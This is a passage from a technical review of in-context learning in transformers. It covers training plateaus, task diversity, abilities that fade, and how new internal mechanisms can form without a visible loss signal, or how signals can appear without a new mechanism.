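When Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer on 65,536 clothing tasks, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the model memorised small biases in the training data. Its training loss fell slightly while its loss on new tasks rose, so anyone testing it on new tasks would have had reason to think training was going wrong shortly before the model learned to learn.

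With larger batches, the model left the plateau after fewer steps but saw more tasks in total before doing so. A larger set of training tasks lengthened the plateau, possibly because it hinders the initial memorising. After 50,000 steps, runs with different settings had memorised, learned to learn or stayed on the plateau. A flat loss curve does not show which of these outcomes a run will reach.

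The plateau can also be avoided. Kirsch and colleagues used one fixed set of labels for part of each batch and shuffled the labels only in the rest. This gave the model something easy to memorise, and the loss fell smoothly with no plateau. The model still learned to learn new tasks from examples, even when the fixed labels made up most of the batch. A model can therefore learn to learn without the abrupt drop in loss that would trigger a detector.

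Adding different kinds of task can also shorten the plateau, although not every combination does. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, trained transformers to work out a hidden function from examples of its inputs and outputs. A model trained only on linear functions left the plateau after 35,600 steps. When each batch mixed six kinds of function, it took 1,900 steps, even though only a sixth of the examples were linear. In another task, the answer is the product of two unknown entries in a list of plus and minus ones. A model trained on this task alone had not learned it after a million steps, but in the mixture it took 2,300 steps.

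This does not contradict the longer plateaus with more clothing tasks, because those tasks were all of one kind and adding more mainly made memorising harder. Kim and colleagues suggest that different kinds of task share some structure, which is easier to learn when seen in several forms. When they took a model that had just left the plateau on one kind of task and trained it on another, it learned the new kind much faster. Starting with a model that had learned to look up repeated items did not help much, so the shared structure is more than an induction head. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) supports the general idea with a mathematical analysis, which found that training first picks up what tasks have in common and then learns their differences much more quickly.

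Kim and colleagues also found that, during the plateau, their models used the examples to recognise the kind of function but not to work out the particular one. If the hidden weights of the linear functions averaged 1, for instance, a model predicted as if every weight were exactly 1. So the models were only identifying the task during the plateau, and they began to learn the particular function from the examples when it ended.

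### Comparing a model with ideal predictors

For some tasks, researchers can calculate what a perfect identifier and a perfect learner would each predict, then check which one a model resembles. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for noisy linear functions with eight hidden weights.

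The ideal identifier averages the weights of all the training tasks, counting each task in proportion to

exp(−E/(2σ²)),

where E is that task's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. The ideal learner uses ridge regression, which estimates the weights as

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The training tasks do not appear in this formula.

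Suppose each task has one hidden weight, the slope of a line through the origin. The training tasks have slopes of 0.5 and 1, and a new task has a slope of 2. Each example from the new task happens to be the point (1, 2), and the noise variance is 0.25. The identifier settles on a slope of 1, the closest training slope, however many examples it is given. The learner estimates 1.60 after one example, 1.88 after four and 1.97 after 16.

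With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the identifier. With more tasks, they became more like the learner. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training longer on the same tasks made a model more like the identifier. Above it, training longer made the model more like the learner, even though the identifier would have had a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks midway between pairs of training tasks. A model trained on 32 tasks failed on them, while one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

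Task diversity depends on how widely the tasks are spread as well as how many there are. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), the training tasks came from one region of a sphere. Models generalised to tasks outside the region once it extended about 45 degrees from its centre. Models trained on a narrower region did better on familiar tasks when given few examples, so a model that does well on familiar tasks may be worse at learning new ones.

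A bigger model may need more training tasks before it learns a general method. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on a fixed set of Markov chains. Models began to handle new chains well with about 64 training chains, but a model four times as wide needed 1,024. Park and colleagues suggest that extra parameters make it easier to store the known chains before the model learns a general method. Raventós and colleagues also found that larger models needed more tasks, up to a point. Kirsch and colleagues, however, found that learning to learn required a large enough model. These findings can both hold if a model must be big enough to carry out the general method, but extra size beyond that makes storing tasks easier.

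### Learning that fades

A model can learn to learn and then go back to identifying known tasks. In Park and colleagues' experiments with 128 chains, the loss on new chains dropped after about 600 steps, when an induction head formed, and then began to rise again. The loss on known chains did not rise.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Identification gives a lower training loss, but it is more complex because the model has to store every task. In their theory, the log-odds that a model uses identification instead of learning are

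γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − C,

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is the advantage of identification in training loss, C is the penalty for its extra complexity, and γ and α are fitted constants. Early in training the penalty dominates, so the model learns. Later the accumulated advantage can outweigh it. The switch comes at

N = (C/(γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks raises C and shrinks ΔL, so the wait grows faster than the number of tasks. If α were one half, halving ΔL would quadruple the wait. The theory has three fitted constants, the third of which is part of C, and it closely predicted the outputs of transformers on three kinds of task.

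Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in their Markov-chain models. The lower one, at about 94 chains, depends on a race between circuits. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled this threshold, and giving the model each chain's identity raised it tenfold. The upper one, estimated at about 7,000 chains, depends on how many chains the model can store. Between the two thresholds, a model first learns to handle new chains and later loses the ability.

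Researchers disagree about how long the ability lasts when there are many training tasks. Raventós and colleagues saw no decline above their threshold in up to two million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift towards identification even with many tasks, although under their theory this could take practically forever. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the ability inevitably fades as the training data grow, unless something limits the model or its training. A storage limit like the one Gibson and colleagues describe would be such a constraint. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), further training worsened predictions on new tasks when there were 10 training tasks but steadily improved them when there were 100.

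Many of these papers call identification "memorising". Cagnetta and Christensen object to the term because their model stores topics rather than documents, and can still predict new documents on known topics.

### What a test of learning to learn needs

Showing that a model has learned to learn requires ruling out the other explanations for its success, which takes at least five evaluations.

| Evaluation | What it helps to exclude |
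|---|---|
| Compare accuracy with no examples, a few and many | Memorised tasks and zero-shot generalisation |
| Use new tasks, such as codes drawn at random after training | Identification of a training task |
| Use a different dataset, or tasks outside the range seen in training | Learning that works for only one family of tasks |
| Keep the test item out of the examples, then repeat with random labels, which should reduce accuracy to chance | Copying and prior knowledge of the answer |
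| Repeat at later checkpoints and, near a threshold, with other seeds | An ability that fades or depends on a lucky run |

Researchers who know the training tasks can also check more directly. Park and colleagues gave a model a sequence from a new Markov chain and inferred transition probabilities from its predictions. If these were closer to those of the training chains than to those of an equally large set of fresh chains, the model was still relying on what it had stored.

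For a language model, random codes are the most practical source of new tasks. Ten labels can be shuffled in about 3.6 million ways, so a model is unlikely to have stored the right code, but it may still recognise the digits or concepts behind the labels. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* describes how recognition and learning can both contribute to one answer, with some attention heads steering the model towards the set of possible labels and others towards the correct label within it. If a model succeeds with new codes but fails on a different dataset, it has learned to learn only within one family of tasks, and any claim that it can learn new tasks should name that family.

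## When does a new mechanism form without a visible signal?

Testing a model on new tasks at every checkpoint takes far more compute than reading its loss curve, so developers may run these tests only when the curve changes suddenly and miss mechanisms that form while it stays smooth. A mechanism may affect too few tokens to noticeably change the average loss, form slowly, or replace another without changing the score. An ability can also disappear while the loss keeps improving, and some measurements work on only one kind of network.

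### Small changes in a large average

If a new mechanism lowers the loss by 2 nats on 0.1% of tokens, the model gives the correct token about 7.4 times as much probability in those places, but the average loss falls by only 0.002 nats. If a hundred such mechanisms formed one after another, each within 1% of training, the total drop of 0.2 nats would look like a steady decline. Induction heads produce a visible bump partly because text is so repetitive that they help with a large share of tokens.

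*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), a method for finding such changes. It tracks the loss on each example separately, then splits each example's loss by direction in weight space, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to the weights. The split by direction matters because one example may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times.

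The part of an example's loss change that POLCA credits to a direction is approximately

(slope of the example's loss along the direction) × (distance the weights moved along it),

plus a small correction for curvature. Suppose the slope along one direction is −0.5 nats per unit and the weights move 0.2 units. The credited change is −0.1 nats. If another direction has a slope of 0.4 and a movement of 0.25, its credited change is +0.1. The example's loss stays the same, but POLCA records both changes.

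Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions in which the loss curved most steeply at successive checkpoints and dropped those along which the average loss rose over training. For each remaining direction, they summed each example's credited changes over time and grouped examples with similarly shaped curves. They counted a hidden breakthrough when a group's curve bent most sharply after the overall loss had levelled off.

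In the first experiment, a transformer with 9 million parameters was trained to add two three-digit numbers. The ordinary loss curves separated the answer's digits by position but not by whether they needed a carry.

| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on each digit | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
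| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

With random numbers, nearly half of the tens and hundreds digits need a carry, so 51.4% is little better than chance. The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, which could search up to 50 directions for a good group, while the ordinary loss had only one set of curves. Randomly chosen directions also produced a group with 90.2% carries, but only 3.1% of their groups had hidden breakthroughs. The choice of directions therefore mattered much more for finding hidden breakthroughs than for finding carries.

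The other model had 40 million parameters and learned from English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that Kangaslahti and colleagues kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Its POLCA curve changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. Along another direction, the loss on phrases that rename a preceding noun moved opposite to the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, and such changes partly cancel in an average. The ordinary loss curves showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

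Kangaslahti and colleagues identified the skills partly by reading the examples in each group, so a sudden change along a direction does not by itself locate a mechanism. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations, which would be difficult for a large model. Developers who know what they are looking for can use less compute by plotting the loss only on the tokens that the mechanism should help, where the 2-nat gain appears as a 2-nat drop in loss.

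### Formation without a sharp edge

A detector of sudden changes will also miss mechanisms that form gradually. For example, function vector heads strengthen over most of training, and Kirsch and colleagues' models learned to learn without a plateau when some of the data had fixed labels.

The same kind of head can form gradually in one model and abruptly in another. Xu tracked attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Attention sinks illustrate this variation, although they are not a learning mechanism. The table gives the number of training tokens, in billions, at the first tested checkpoint where attention sinks made up a given share of all heads.

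| Share of heads | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 30% | 80 | 264 | 104 |
| 50% | 300 | 264 | 419 |

OLMo and OLMoE learned from the same data, but OLMoE sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The share jumped from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints in OLMo but climbed slowly in OLMoE. Even OLMo's jump may have been less abrupt than it looks, because the two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, or about 5% of training.

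Developers can catch gradual formation by checking whether a score has passed a fixed level, rather than how fast it is changing. Xu's results suggest that the same level can be used throughout a training run. For induction, Xu measured the ratio of a head's attention to the correct token to its attention elsewhere. When Xu replaced the correct token with a random one, 99% of the ratios stayed below about 2 at all five Pythia checkpoints tested, while real induction heads reached more than 100. However, when the change appears to happen still depends on the level chosen. For attention sinks in Pythia, it could be 6 billion or 300 billion tokens into training.

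### The same score from different heads

The ICL score can also stay constant while some heads stop contributing and others take over.

Xu used ablation to see what happened to early induction heads that later lost their induction attention pattern. In Pythia, removing these heads when they first formed lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points. Removing them at the end of training made no meaningful difference, because they had become attention sinks. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had instead begun to attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which can help other heads find what to copy. Removing one of them still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Another OLMoE head had never shown the induction pattern, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. These OLMoE drops are large relative to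 the intact models' accuracy on this test, which was only about 4–5% by the end of training, but such low accuracy also makes the measurements noisy.

A score based on where heads attend would miss both OLMoE heads. To follow the mechanism, developers would need to repeat the ablations at several checkpoints and include heads that this score misses.

A study of grammar shows the same problem more clearly. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested whether Pythia models choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Ten 410-million-parameter models reached a median accuracy of 96.9% by step 2,000 of 143,000 and finished at 91.7%. The mechanism inside the models kept changing. In a one-billion-parameter model, two attention heads controlled the choice early in training and a different head controlled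 it later.

Yao and colleagues measured each component's role with two quantities. Let G be the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are". Then

necessity = (G for "key" − G after ablation) / (G for "key"),

sufficiency = (G for "key" − G after swapping) / (G for "key" − G for "keys").

Swapping means replacing the component's output with its output for the other sentence. If G is 3 for "key" and −3 for "keys", and swapping one head's output lowers the first value to 0, the head's sufficiency is 50%. The smallest group of neurons to reach 50% on both measures tended to shrink during training, though not steadily. In the billion-parameter model, the group had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000.

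Changes in mechanism with little change in accuracy seem to be common. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examined ten training runs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on four tasks. Accuracy differed by less than two points between successive checkpoints in 161 comparisons, and in 106 of these, the smallest set of heads found to be sufficient for the task changed in size.

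Different attention heads may carry out the same procedure, so a change of heads does not always mean a new mechanism has formed. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) worked out a finished model's procedure for one task, then measured whether earlier checkpoints already followed it. According to Yao and colleagues, that study found that the procedure stayed stable even as the heads changed. To detect new mechanisms, developers therefore need to test the procedure as well as list the heads.

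### Losing an ability while the loss improves

In-context learning can also disappear without warning in the loss curve. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave transformers eight labelled images of handwritten characters and asked for the label of a ninth. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels instead, and one cannot tell from training accuracy which strategy it used.

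Singh and colleagues therefore used two separate tests. One randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters, so that only the examples revealed the answer. The other left the ninth character out of the examples, so that the model could only answer from memory. In runs of up to 50 million steps, accuracy on the in-context learning test rose above chance and then fell, while accuracy on the memory test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, so the ability had looked permanent.

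Adding layers had no consistent effect on the decline of in-context learning. Wider models and more kinds of character slowed it. A moderate penalty on large weights stopped it for as long as the experiments ran, but a stronger penalty brought it back. The penalty also helped when applied only to the MLP layers, which other research links to memorised information, but not when applied only to the attention layers. This suggests that memorised labels were competing with in-context learning.

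Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined this competition in a transformer with two attention layers and two labelled examples per input, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. The final strategy was a mixture. The model remembered which label belonged to each character, but could use this knowledge only if the label appeared somewhere in the input, even next to the wrong character. To see which strategy dominated, they swapped the labels of the two examples. Early in training, the model mostly followed the swapped labels, but by the end it always gave the label it had memorised.

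The two strategies share the second layer, whose heads copy a label from the input. Changes in that layer's weights hardly mattered to the switch between strategies. When the experimenters put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved much as before. The switch came from the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. Someone who compared only the copying heads' weights between checkpoints would have missed it.

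Sharing a layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network stayed on a long plateau. When it received a second layer from the end of an ordinary run, it learned quickly. "Coopetition" is the study's word for this mixture of cooperation and competition, which its toy model expresses as

L = (‖a₀b₀c₀ − abc‖² + μ) × ‖d₀b₀c₀ − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖².

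The letters a, b, c and d each stand for a list of numbers that training adjusts, and the subscript 0 marks a list's target. The lists b and c represent the shared second layer, while a represents the first layer's role in in-context learning and d its role in the memorising strategy. The α term penalises having both a and d, and μ makes in-context learning slightly worse than memorising in the long run. d takes longer to learn because it is eight times as long as a. In simulations, a nearly reaches its target and then returns to zero as d develops.

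If μ is zero, the model predicts that in-context learning will last. Singh and colleagues tested this by including an exact copy of the image to be labelled among the examples, which makes matching easier. In-context learning then persisted, and it showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model either.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers an explanation that does not require competing circuits. Training always pushes the model towards memorising its tasks, but the general solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorised one. The model therefore passes near the general solution before it fits its training tasks closely. In both accounts, in-context learning is a stage in learning something else, so neither gives a reason to expect a visible signal in the training loss.

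Some evidence points to a similar loss in language models. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) tested a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters on syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are". With ordinary letters, the model's accuracy rose to nearly 100% during training. When X was a token the model had never seen, accuracy rose early and then fell below the 50% expected from guessing between Y and Z. Such tokens are unusual, so this does not show that everyday few-shot learning declines. But a test with only familiar letters would have shown steady improvement while the more general ability disappeared.

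A model may be able to regain the lost ability. Anand and colleagues trained a large version of GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text while temporarily replacing 10% of tokens with random ones, and its accuracy with unseen tokens rose from 2% to 92.7%. Detecting the decline requires repeating tests with random labels, swapped labels or unseen tokens until training ends. Singh and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers might otherwise miss it because it is gradual.

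### Networks without attention heads

A network without attention heads has no prefix-matching scores. Mamba, for example, is a state-space model, which reads text in order and carries information forward in a fixed-size internal state. In *Mamba* (2023), a two-layer model trained on a synthetic induction task with 256-token sequences solved the task perfectly on sequences of up to about a million tokens. A search for induction heads would have found nothing in this model, but a simple test of whether a model can complete repeated sequences works on any architecture.

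We need a more general method to find out how such a model does this. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models on inputs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3. They replaced the first "C" with another token, which removes the information needed to answer. They then restored the model's original internal state at one position, just before the second layer, and checked whether the model gave the correct answer again. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for the largest models.

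| Condition | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 100% | 90.3% |
| First "C" replaced | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| State restored at "3" | 100% | 5.4% |
| State restored at the final "C" | 4.3% | 90.3% |

The transformer's first layer had stored the information that "C" came before "3" at the position of "3", as a previous-token head does. Mamba had stored nothing useful at that position, and its first layer had already moved the answer to the final position. Mamba did not appear to use induction at this stage.

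Arora and colleagues then examined Mamba's layers. Each contains a short convolution, which mixes information from the current position with the three before it. In nine of the ten models that learned the task to some degree, the convolution carried information about "C" forward to the next letter, "F", instead of "3". The rest of the layer could then retrieve the answer. They count this as induction because the model still links the two tokens before retrieving one of them. Without the convolution, Mamba could not learn the task.

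But the architecture alone does not determine the mechanism. On another task, where the linked tokens were not always adjacent, Mamba without short convolutions learned a two-layer mechanism much like the transformer's. These models were small and trained on artificial tasks, but *Towards Universality* (2024) also reports a Mamba induction circuit that resembles the transformer's with slight differences.

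*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a substitute for the prefix-matching score that takes less compute and could be used routinely. It compares Mamba's internal states at matching positions in a repeated sequence. The states were very similar, which suggests that the model detects the repetition. Testing whether its predictions depend on that similarity requires an intervention like the one Arora and colleagues used.

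## When does a signal appear without a new mechanism?

A detector sensitive enough to catch small or gradual changes will also respond to changes unrelated to a new mechanism. These can come from the training process (such as a switch to different data), from the measurement, or from how a developer plots and searches the results.

### New data, longer inputs and changes of learning rate

The training loss depends on the text as well as the model, and developers often change the text partway through a run. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did this with a 375-billion-parameter model. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps on the old text mixture and 1.10 over the first 100 steps on the new one. After 240,000 more steps it was still 0.98. These losses were measured on different text, so the increase does not show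 that the model got worse. The team had also reset the optimiser and raised the learning rate again from near zero, so readers cannot tell from the curve how much each change affected the loss.

A sudden drop is easier to mistake for a new mechanism. Later in the same run, the team lengthened the inputs from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and changed the data again. The loss fell from 0.65 to 0.51 at the switch, then only to 0.46 over the next 15,000 steps. Longer inputs can lower the average loss even if the model predicts each position exactly as before, because a larger share of positions then have plenty of text before them. If a model's loss is 2.0 nats over the first 8,000 tokens and 1.8 over the rest, its average is 2.0 on inputs of 8,000 tokens and 1.85 on inputs of 32,000.

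The text can also change without anyone intending it. Marin, an open laboratory that publishes records of its training runs, saw the training loss of a 32-billion-parameter model shift to a new level near step 190,000 and stay there. The data mixture had not changed, and the loss on held-out text, which the model does not train on, stayed the same. Marin blamed its shuffling formula, which chose the text at position

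p(x) = (a × x + b) mod N

for the x-th draw from N texts. If a is 3, for example, training takes every third text in the original order, so similar documents stay close together.

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces 16 brief dips in the loss in each training phase to duplicated pieces of long documents. The data pipeline had sorted the text so that these duplicates fell at about the same place in each of 16 data files. The report also describes a sudden fall in the load-balancing loss, which tracks how evenly a model spreads tokens over its sub-networks, when the developers moved training from 32 machines to 16. This loss fell because the software estimated the balance from a running average that now covered more pieces of each batch, not because the model's behaviour had changed.

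Measuring loss on held-out text reveals Marin's shuffling problem, but it does not rule out the learning rate as a cause of a drop in loss. While training an earlier model with 8 billion parameters, Marin repeatedly lowered the learning rate for a short time, and loss fell on both the training data and similar held-out text. Marin also tracked a running average of the model's recent weights. At a high learning rate, this average predicted held-out text better than the current weights did, by a fairly steady 0.015 bits per byte. Part of the drop at a lower learning rate therefore probably comes from the weights fluctuating less.

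A constant learning rate can have the opposite effect. In *Pangu Ultra* (2025), the loss fell more slowly during a stage with a constant rate, while benchmark scores kept improving steadily.

### Spikes and recoveries

Temporary instability in training can also make the loss spike, meaning that it rises sharply and then falls back. A detector that checks only for a fast fall would flag the recovery as a loss bump. The loss usually returns to its earlier trend after a spike, but stays below that trend after a real bump.

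To find spikes, the K2 Team compared the loss at each step with its recent median:

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × typical deviation from the median).

Here the typical deviation is also a median, so a few extreme steps hardly affect it. The team counted a spike whenever z exceeded 5 and found 977 of them in the training histories that led to its six final models. In the first phase of the largest model, half of the spikes lasted four steps or fewer.

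The number of spikes depends heavily on how developers train a model. The same team's earlier model, in *K2-V2* (2025), had most of its spikes in the first 40% of training, especially the first 20%, when induction heads also form. In *K2-Horizon*, only about half came that early, perhaps because most of its models trained at the peak learning rate throughout. The three models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) had no spikes. A false-alarm rate measured on one run may therefore be wrong for another.

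Most spikes seem to do little lasting damage. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model of biological sequences and text, reports nearly the same loss on held-out data for checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike. But *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) warns that spikes lasting many steps can push benchmark results close to random guessing. If a developer first tests a model during such a spike, the recovery will look like a new ability.

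Benchmark scores can collapse and recover while the loss stays smooth. At one checkpoint of a 3.7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon*, the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 15. Both had recovered by the next tested checkpoint. Someone who saw only those two checkpoints might have concluded that the model had suddenly learned to reason.

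### A higher score from worse prediction

The in-context learning score is a difference between two losses, so it rises if a model gets worse at predicting early tokens. In each of the last three rows below, the score has risen from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Case | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Late prediction improves | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
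| Early prediction gets worse | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Both get worse, early prediction more so | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

The in-context learning score measures how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th, so it can rise even when both losses get worse, if the loss at the 50th token increases more. This is probably why the score usually rose when Olsson and colleagues ablated heads other than induction heads. The same could happen during training, for example if developers switch the training data from prose to code but keep testing on prose. Plotting the two losses separately shows whether this has happened. A rise in the score is evidence of better use of context only if the loss at the 500th token has fallen. Even then, the model may have gained knowledge that happens to help more with late tokens.

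### All-or-nothing tests

Some measures make steady progress look like a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. It applies equally to successive checkpoints of one model.

If a model gives each correct token probability p and its errors are independent, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability about p^L. The average number of wrong tokens is about L × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The table shows both measures for a five-token answer as the loss on each token repeatedly halves.

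| Loss per token (nats) | Each token right | All five right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

With only 100 test questions, a model in the first row would almost certainly score zero, which hides the early progress completely.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the way performance is measured can produce a sudden jump, using GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition problems. Exact-answer accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined claims of sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these claims relied on either an exact match with the answer or the choice of the correct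 option. Finally, they produced an artificial jump in networks that reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly with network size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen threshold rose suddenly.

These results show that a jump in accuracy is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. They do not rule out such changes, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.

Later studies found jumps that remain under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams. Performance began to improve only when the training loss fell below a certain level, whether performance was measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct option or the squared error of the probabilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition with different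 random seeds. The models fell into distinct clusters even when measured by the highest loss on any token in the answer rather than by whether the whole answer was right.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also criticises the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps on BIG-Bench, which divides the full range of scores by the typical step between neighbouring models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 points and a typical step of 10 points, which gives 8.5. This is below their threshold for a jump, even though the last step is 70 points.

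Even a continuous measure can exaggerate a change. Suppose an attention head chooses among 100 positions, and its matching score for the correct one rises steadily from 2 to 4, 6 and 8 while the others stay at zero. The softmax turns these scores into attention shares of 7%, 36%, 80% and 97%. The head copies information in proportion to its attention, so the jump affects how much it copies, but the matching that produces the jump has developed steadily.

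The metric argument therefore explains some sudden gains on tests, but not the induction phase change. The loss, the ICL score and the prefix-matching score are all continuous, and changing the architecture moved the whole change to a different time. It also does not explain the results of Baherwani and colleagues, because the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, rose sharply as attention patterns changed.

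### Axes and windows

A logarithmic horizontal axis can make a steady change look sudden. Suppose a score rises in direct proportion to training, from 0 to 0.4 over 10 billion tokens. If the axis runs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the score reaches only 0.04 in the first two thirds of the plot and gains the other 0.36 in the last third.

A linear axis can mislead too. If the score rises by the same amount each time the training tokens double, it plots as a straight line on the logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, it reaches half its final value by about 316 million tokens, or 3% of training, and then seems to level off. Anyone who calls a change abrupt should therefore state the scale. A sharp bend is better evidence if it appears on both scales.

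A developer who chooses the window after seeing the curve, then reports the largest rise as if it were the only one tested, will also often find an impressive rise in pure noise. If the changes in score between checkpoints are independent, normally distributed noise, the chance that any one change is a rise of more than three standard deviations is about 1 in 740. Among 500 changes, the chance of at least one such rise is about 49%.

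A jump is more likely to appear by chance when developers try many tasks and measures. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures per task and about ten model families. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations, and some will probably show a jump by chance. Choosing the measure and threshold in advance helps. For induction heads, developers can also use the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to estimate where to look before seeing the curve.

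### How many alarms are real?

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if new mechanisms are rare. Suppose a training run has 500 intervals between checkpoints, and a new mechanism forms in five of them. The detector catches 80% of new mechanisms and gives a false alarm in 2% of the other intervals. It will then raise

- 0.80 × 5 = 4 true alarms, and
- 0.02 × 495 = 9.9 false alarms.

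Only about 29% of alarms correspond to a new mechanism. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise this share to about 80% if the number of mechanisms detected stayed the same.

Another option is to require two measures to change together, which helps most when they have different sources of error. If each has the original error rates and their errors are independent, they will jointly detect an average of 3.2 of the five mechanisms and give 0.2 false alarms, so about 94% of joint alarms would be real. But if half of the false alarms come from something that affects both measures, such as a change of learning rate, about five false alarms remain and the share falls to about 39%.

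All these figures depend on how often mechanisms form, which nobody knows for a large language model. If small mechanisms form throughout training, more of the signals come from a new mechanism, although each mechanism may matter less.

### Checks that separate the cases

Repeating a run with a different seed helps identify instability. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) shows two runs in which spikes appeared at different steps while ordinary fluctuations matched. But an artefact of the schedule or the data order recurs at the same step in every run that shares them. A real ability can also appear at different times, as it did across the ten seeds of each Pythia model, so different timing does not prove that a signal is spurious.

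Restarting from an earlier checkpoint takes less compute, but repeating a change from a nearby checkpoint does not show that a mechanism has formed, because the checkpoint may already contain the instability. In *K2-Horizon*, the loss once rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, and the spike disappeared when the K2 Team restarted about 2,100 steps earlier. In another case, restarts from a checkpoint about 40 steps before a spike reproduced it in five of the six attempts that got that far. That spike disappeared only when the team went back another 3,500 steps.

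A control run leaves out the suspected cause of a signal. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), the loss of a small Hindi language model improved steadily when the model was trained in one stage, but jumped in a version whose data changed between stages. Marin restarted its 32-billion-parameter model from step 160,000 with a better shuffle, and the shift in training loss disappeared. But Marin also replaced the mathematics data, so the rerun does not fully isolate the effect of the shuffle.

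Control runs are useful only if two similar runs stay close enough for a difference to stand out. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) suggests that they can. When a one-billion-parameter model was trained again with several small experiments added to the data, its loss closely followed that of the original run.

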